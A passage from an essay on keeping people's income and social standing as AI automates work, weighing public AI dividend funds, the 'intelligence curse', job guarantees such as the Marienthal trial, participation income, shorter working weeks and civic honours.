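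Some politicians on the right also like the idea of a public stake. Donald Trump told reporters in June that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice-President JD Vance, speaking of Trump's support, described a preference for "pre-distribution", which means giving people assets at the start instead of cash later. In Britain, the Labour MP Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns. In a survey described by Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock.

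Policy analysts told The Center Square that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies abroad, a problem that national capital taxes also face. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies are too unlike the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds for the comparison to work, and one clear difference is that oil fields cannot move abroad.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want the state as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises a related conflict of interest, since a government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose money whenever its regulators restrained the company.

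The choice between a fund and individual accounts also matters for standing. A person with an account has property in Meade's sense, which they can keep, sell or leave to their children. But some would sell it and be left with nothing, and under full automation they could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel think governments might have to cap how fast people spend such assets. Nobody can gamble away a share in a common fund, but its owner has little control over it. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares held by Sanders's fund.

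The companies themselves say money would not be enough. Anthropic calls financial support necessary but not sufficient, because "there is dignity in work". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that shares its title with the company's proposals, Amodei says he thinks the need for meaning and purpose matters more than the economic problem, but that policy cannot address it directly. That seems too pessimistic, at least about social standing, because the Finnish and Kenyan results suggest that governments can make a payment more or less humiliating without changing its size.

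### Whether people without work could insist on a share

All these plans need somebody to keep paying. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that this is their weak point. The essays develop L Rudolf L's worry that states and companies would stop needing people. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which some states with plentiful oil or minerals neglect their people. Oil money comes in whether or not citizens are healthy and educated, so such a government can let schools decay and spend the money on its supporters and army. Drago and Laine fear that income from AI would have the same effect everywhere.

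Workers have often won concessions because employers could not do without them, as when a bus drivers' strike stops the buses. People living on a basic income could not stop anything by striking, so their payments would continue only while the payers chose to make them or voters could compel the payers to do so.

Barnett and colleagues note that rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners and disabled people, whose work employers mostly don't need, so being unneeded does not by itself make people powerless. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old. Owners of machines would have no similar reason to expect to live on a basic income one day. Social spending also grew while states still depended on workers, so its growth cannot show what states would do once they stopped depending on them.

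Trammell and Patel expect that democracy could survive if people planned for it. They suggest that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which technology may spread widely even when production needs hardly anyone. They add that societies might find deliberate ways to keep power spread out, just as people who once got fit through physical work now go to the gym. A reader replied beneath the essay that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, the reader argued, a government would have good reason to want fewer free people. The reader also doubted that people would keep their capital, because AI systems would know more about new kinds of assets and might end up owning them.

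The reply about destruction is unattractive even if it is true, since a population that gets its income by being dangerous would probably be feared instead of esteemed. A better reply is that people still have votes and jobs, and the owners of AI companies still worry about them. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes Amodei's January warning to billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". That gives the public a reason to secure its share now, in constitutions and individually owned property, before employers stop needing workers.

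A public fund could make the problem worse in one respect, because a government that received trillions of dollars in dividends from AI companies would depend less on its taxpayers, as oil states do. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) disagree in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Norway's example supports their view, since the country has stayed democratic with an enormous oil fund. But it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and a fund may do much less good where courts and elections are weak.

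The same uncertainty affects people's status. Someone whose income depends on another person's goodwill has a reason to flatter them, as the courtiers at Versailles did, while someone whose income no official can stop is free to ignore what officials think of them.

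## Keeping jobs, or giving standing to other roles

An income that nobody can cut off makes people independent, but it does not give them a recognised place in society. Governments could try to give them one by keeping people in work after machines become cheaper, or by raising the standing of roles outside paid work.

### When it makes sense to keep people working

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work*, ask how a society should share out work and income as machines replace people. They begin with one person who values goods and free time and needs a minimum of goods to survive. Besides any wage, the person has other income, such as dividends or a state payment. If the wage and other income together cannot cover the minimum, the person dies. If the other income alone cannot cover it, the person has to work. If it can, work is a choice, and it makes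 sense only while the goods it buys are worth more to the person than the free time it takes up.

A simple formula shows where the choice ends. Suppose that satisfaction is

ln(C − 10) + ln(F),

where C is what the person consumes, 10 is the minimum and F is the share of time they keep free. The table shows the best share of time to spend working.

| Pay for working all the time | Other income 40 | Other income 80 | Other income 120 |
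|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 35% | 15% | 0% |

As people's income from sources other than work grows, those with low pay stop working first, and eventually everybody stops. Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who cares equally about everyone and can freely set how much each person works and receives. The planner would give everyone the same income and end work in the same order, starting with the least productive. Welfare systems that push the least productive people into jobs do the opposite.

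That order suits a model of goods and free time, but it could hurt people's standing, because everyone would know that the first people to stop working were those whose work was worth least.

The answer changes when jobs provide things besides pay, such as identity or company. If these benefits make a person's first hour of work worth more to them than an hour of free time, the planner never ends their job, even if it produces nothing. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that most jobs are like this. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work, and suggest that a payment below their present wage could fully compensate such people for stopping work.

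Even a job that people love does not need public money, because somebody with a secure income could do it for little or no pay. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for subsidies only where workers don't take all the benefits of work into account. Work may benefit other people, for example by supporting social ties or political stability. Workers may also overlook benefits to themselves, as when a lonely man turns down a job that would have given him a routine. If an hour of work provides $3 of benefits to others and $2 of benefits that the worker overlooks, the right subsidy is $5 an hour.

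Korinek and Juelfs also count the rank that hard workers take from others as a harm. If the same hour of work took $4 worth of rank from rivals, the subsidy would fall to $1. So their analysis gives governments a reason to support jobs that help people respect one another, but not to support jobs for the rank they bring.

### Nostalgic jobs

Some jobs might survive without a subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs call a job nostalgic if people hire a human for it only because the worker is human, even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. The idea overlaps with Imas's relational sector, but Korinek and Juelfs are less confident than Imas that the preference for human workers would last.

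Customers would have to be able to tell people from machines. A robot priest with an excellent grasp of human feelings might pass for a person by making a few deliberate mistakes. Customers would also have to keep preferring people, which could come to seem cruel if artificial judges were fairer or driverless vehicles killed fewer pedestrians. And they would need enough income to pay for human service. Even then, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if too few of these jobs survived.

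Legislators could reserve some jobs for humans by law. Judges and lawmakers would then keep their authority, and probably their standing. But there are few such jobs. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators and 535 members of Congress, for more than 260 million adults.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

A job guarantee is a public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it. In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began one in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, the subject of a famous 1930s study of unemployment. Until March 2024, residents who had been out of work for at least nine months could get about eight weeks of training and then a job. Some went to ordinary employers, who received a wage subsidy. Most of the others joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. One 60-year-old man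 had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years before the programme gave him work archiving Marienthal's history.

The employment service designed the trial with two economists, Kasy and Lehner, who describe it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). The economists sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar backgrounds and randomly chose who in each pair would start first. One group began work in December 2020 and the other in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 could compare people who had started with people still waiting.

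| February 2021 | Started in December | Starting in April |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Economic security (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Well-being (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Social recognition (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Social status (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.60 |

People in the early group felt better and more recognised, but they did not rate their social status higher. Only about 20 people in each group answered, so the estimates are rough.

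Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without the programme. In February 2022, participants did score higher on status than people in those towns, at 0.61 compared with 0.47. The group still waiting for jobs in 2021 had already scored higher than people in those towns, so the promise of a job may have been enough to raise their rating.

The status score is an imperfect measure of other people's esteem, though. It combined a ladder with questions about recent and expected changes in the person's status. The instructions for the ladder put people with the least respected jobs "or no job" at the bottom, so anyone who expected to start work had a reason to place themselves higher. Only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered. The finding on recognition is more reliable because it comes from the random comparison, but it too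 concerns how people felt, and Kasy and Lehner did not ask the neighbours.

To see whether the guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones, the researchers compared the area with a weighted average of towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1 per cent of working-age residents, and short-term unemployment did not rise systematically. No one who finished the training and got an offer turned it down, although there was no penalty for refusing.

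The version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) that a journal accepted in February puts the programme's extra cost at €237 per participant per month and the gain in participants' income at €102. An earlier version found that the two matched. On the new figures, the programme is good value only if its other benefits, such as recognition, are worth about €135 a month to each participant. That seems plausible, given how eagerly people took the jobs.

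Guaranteed jobs can also lead to ordinary ones. A larger programme gave long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2025) found that taking part raised regular employment by 43 percentage points two years after the programme ended. This benefit depends on employers still wanting to hire people, so full automation would remove it.

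### Whether an unnecessary job would earn respect

A job can be unnecessary because the task is pointless, or because the task is useful but a machine could do it. Neither was true of the Marienthal jobs. Participants ran a public vegetable garden and looked after animals for a centre that treats disabled children, and much of this would probably not have happened without the programme. The sociologists Quinz and Flecker, who interviewed participants, concluded that the benefits depended on purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances.

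France has a larger scheme, whose name means "zero long-term unemployment area". Local companies offer permanent jobs at about the minimum wage to long-term unemployed people, who choose their own hours. The work must be socially useful and must not compete with existing businesses. Jany-Catrice and Vatan (2026) report in *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée* that lasting work improved people's self-esteem, health and social ties, but say the workers' circumstances vary too much for solid statistical comparisons.

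They also report that the companies hired quickly but could not compete with other firms and had little money for premises or machines, so some workers had too little to do or got tasks meant only to keep them busy. The fund that runs the scheme then pressed the companies to sell more. Some companies gave up growing vegetables and took subcontracts from large firms, which disappointed workers who had joined to do something for their area. A guarantee can therefore lose its meaning when workers have too little to do, or when companies try to make the work look economic.

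Workers rarely left the scheme, and only 30 per cent of those who did worked even one day in the next six months. For most, it probably offered the best job they could get. Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) reports that the scheme has about 4,000 workers in 85 areas and that a law of 30 November made it permanent. Its funding is less secure, and in ASH's *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses* (2026) the scheme's vice-president warns that 1,200 jobs could disappear.

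Korinek and Juelfs mention another way to preserve jobs, in which a government would require companies to hire a certain number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. If the penalty were $30,000 for each missing worker, a company would pay up to $30,000 a year to somebody who produced nothing. Competition for these workers would encourage companies to make the jobs pleasant, but colleagues and customers would know that the company had hired them to avoid the penalty. Gulf citizens in surplus government posts are in a similar position, and part of their standing comes from being citizens.

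Under full automation, even work in the vegetable garden would be unnecessary in the second sense, because a machine could do it. Neither the Austrian nor the French evidence covers that case. Respect for the gardener would depend on whether people valued having a neighbour tend the garden, and on whether the gardener was free to do the work well.

### Paying people to take part

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed something between a basic income and a job guarantee. *The Case for a Participation Income* (Atkinson, 1996) argues for a regular payment that would supplement social insurance. People would get it for paid work, as well as for job hunting, study, caring for a child or a disabled relative, and approved volunteering. People too old or ill to do these things would get it too. Eurocarers' *‘Towards a participation income for family carers’ report published* quotes his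 principle that the state pays "in exchange for an activity that is useful for the society".

A participation income could help carers' standing because they could say they were being paid for something. Carers and students would also qualify for it alongside employees. Pérez‐Muñoz argues in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities* that it should do more to meet unmet social needs than hoping that people on a basic income will volunteer.

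Some current rules put looking for a job ahead of other roles. In the Netherlands, according to *Fewer obligations for welfare recipients more social and economic activities*, people on social assistance need explicit permission from their municipality to volunteer, study, care intensively for a relative or start a business, because these activities might interfere with their job search.

It is hard to decide which activities should count. Most people would accept care for a disabled parent, but they might disagree about running a chess club, praying for others or campaigning against the government that pays. If the list were broad, nearly everybody would qualify, and the payment would in effect be a basic income that people had to apply for. Enforcing a narrow list would require inspectors. If officials spent one hour a year checking each of 50 million adults, and each official worked 1,500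 hours a year, the checks would take about 33,000 officials. People whose activities didn't qualify would also lose more standing than they would without a test.

Restricting the payment to family carers avoids much of this, because officials already assess who needs care. Family Carers Ireland's *Towards a participation income for family carers* proposes a payment that Irish carers would qualify for through the care they provide, without a means test. It would be fully in place by January 2027 and would at first be no lower than the existing carers' allowance.

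### Shorter working weeks

Another response is to share out the remaining work. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and machines start doing three-quarters of that work, 25 people could keep full-time jobs or all 100 could work 10 hours. Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), supports shorter hours together with better work, as an alternative to the views of economists who want to keep people employed and of writers who want to abolish work.

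A very short week might preserve many of the benefits of a job. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed some 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving from no job to one of eight hours a week or less was enough to improve mental health. Longer hours had no clear further benefit. The Rohingya refugees' job also took only about seven and a half hours a week. In both places, having any job set people apart from the unemployed, so the results may exaggerate the benefit of a ten-hour week if everyone worked one.

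In the best-known recent trials, 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries tried a four-day week for six months without a pay cut. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that burnout fell and job satisfaction and health improved, while workers at 12 comparison companies showed no such change. But the organisations had volunteered, and they prepared by cutting wasted time so that the same staff could do the same work in fewer hours, which creates no jobs for anyone else.

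Evidence on sharing jobs is less encouraging. In *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999), Jennifer Hunt studied West German industries whose unions had won shorter hours in order to create jobs. Hourly wages rose enough to protect monthly pay, and total employment probably fell. Korinek and Juelfs warn more generally against assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. If shorter hours make each hour more expensive, employers may buy fewer hours, and they have an extra reason to automate. Governments could subsidise the difference, but they would then be paying for the jobs much as they do under a job guarantee. Sharing also works only where people can do one another's jobs, so a hospital could not give half of a surgeon's work to a clerk.

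### Whether governments can raise the standing of a role

Medals and titles are the cheapest way to give standing to roles other than jobs. The economist Jana Gallus tested symbolic awards in an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, published in 2017. Giving them to randomly chosen new editors raised the share who were still contributing the next month by about 20 per cent. But awards are valuable partly because few people get them. Britain honours about 1,200 people twice a year. At that rate, fewer than one adult in 400 would have an honour after fifty years.

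Communist governments tried on a much larger scale to raise the standing of manual workers. When the sociologists Adam Sarapata and Włodzimierz Wesołowski surveyed Warsaw in the late 1950s, residents ranked skilled manual workers above office clerks, the reverse of the usual order in the West. Professors and doctors still ranked near the top. The government had also raised skilled workers' pay relative to clerks' pay, so the survey can't separate the effects of public praise and higher pay.

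Finland raised the requirements for teaching by moving the training of primary teachers into universities in the 1970s and later requiring a master's degree. Teaching there now attracts many more applicants than there are places. A country could do the same for professional carers, whose jobs usually need little training. But higher entry requirements raise a role's prestige partly by keeping people out, so they would do little for a society that wants a respected role for everyone. Better pay alone might also help, although Spain's care assistants gained prestige without moving up the wage ranking.

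Civic service can change opinions more slowly. From 1961, young West German men who refused military service did civilian service instead, often in hospitals and care homes. At first, many people called them shirkers. By the 1990s well over 100,000 were serving at a time, care homes relied on them, and the insult had largely faded. Germany suspended conscription in 2011 and replaced civilian service with a voluntary scheme open to adults of all ages. Attitudes to the army changed over the same decades, so the case is suggestive at best, but it fits the other evidence that people respect those they depend on.

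All these governments changed something besides the words they used, such as pay, training or who did the work. A campaign to praise parents and volunteers would probably do little by itself.

### How the responses compare

| Response | Cost | Dignity | Freedom | Some jobs left | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | Moderate | Good if tasks are useful | Good if refusal has no penalty | Strong | Depends on valuing human effort |
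| Participation income | High, plus checks | Good for carers | Officials decide what counts | Useful for care and study | Care for particular people may last |
| Shorter week | Output or subsidies | Keeps ordinary jobs | Limits those who want long hours | Helps where people can swap jobs | No jobs to share |
| Jobs reserved for humans | Worse or dearer service | High | Users lose the choice of a machine | Protects a few jobs | Lasts as long as the law does |
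| Honours and civic service | Low to moderate | High for a few, or brief | Good if voluntary | A supplement to jobs | Works if people value the service |

While some jobs remain, a voluntary job guarantee has the best evidence behind it, and a basic income would probably improve it. Korinek and Juelfs show that people with other income offer less labour, which raises wages and makes employers provide better conditions. It is also easier to respect someone for taking a guaranteed job if they could afford to refuse it. The Marienthal results might not carry over to a scheme that withdrew benefits from those who refused, because everybody in Marienthal had chosen to work.

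For the long run, Korinek and Juelfs reject a duty to work. People disagree about which benefits of work deserve support, so requiring work lets some citizens impose their view on others. There may also be cheaper ways to provide the same benefits, since a class or a club can offer routine and company without anyone doing a pointless task. They suggest that governments create customs like those of retirement for people without work, and describe the end of work as a rest that humanity has earned. In the meantime, they would support jobs for those who want them, perhaps until a generation grows up that no longer learns from its parents to prize hard work.

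They offer this as a conjecture, and it is more convincing for routine and company than for standing among strangers, who rarely know what someone does for a club. Strangers recognise public offices more easily. A country could reserve roles such as juror, school governor or local councillor for people and rotate who holds them. If one adult in fifty held such an office at any time, for a year each, nearly everyone could serve once in a fifty-year adult life. For people to spend ten years in office, one adult in five would have to be serving at any time, and the country would need that many offices worth holding.
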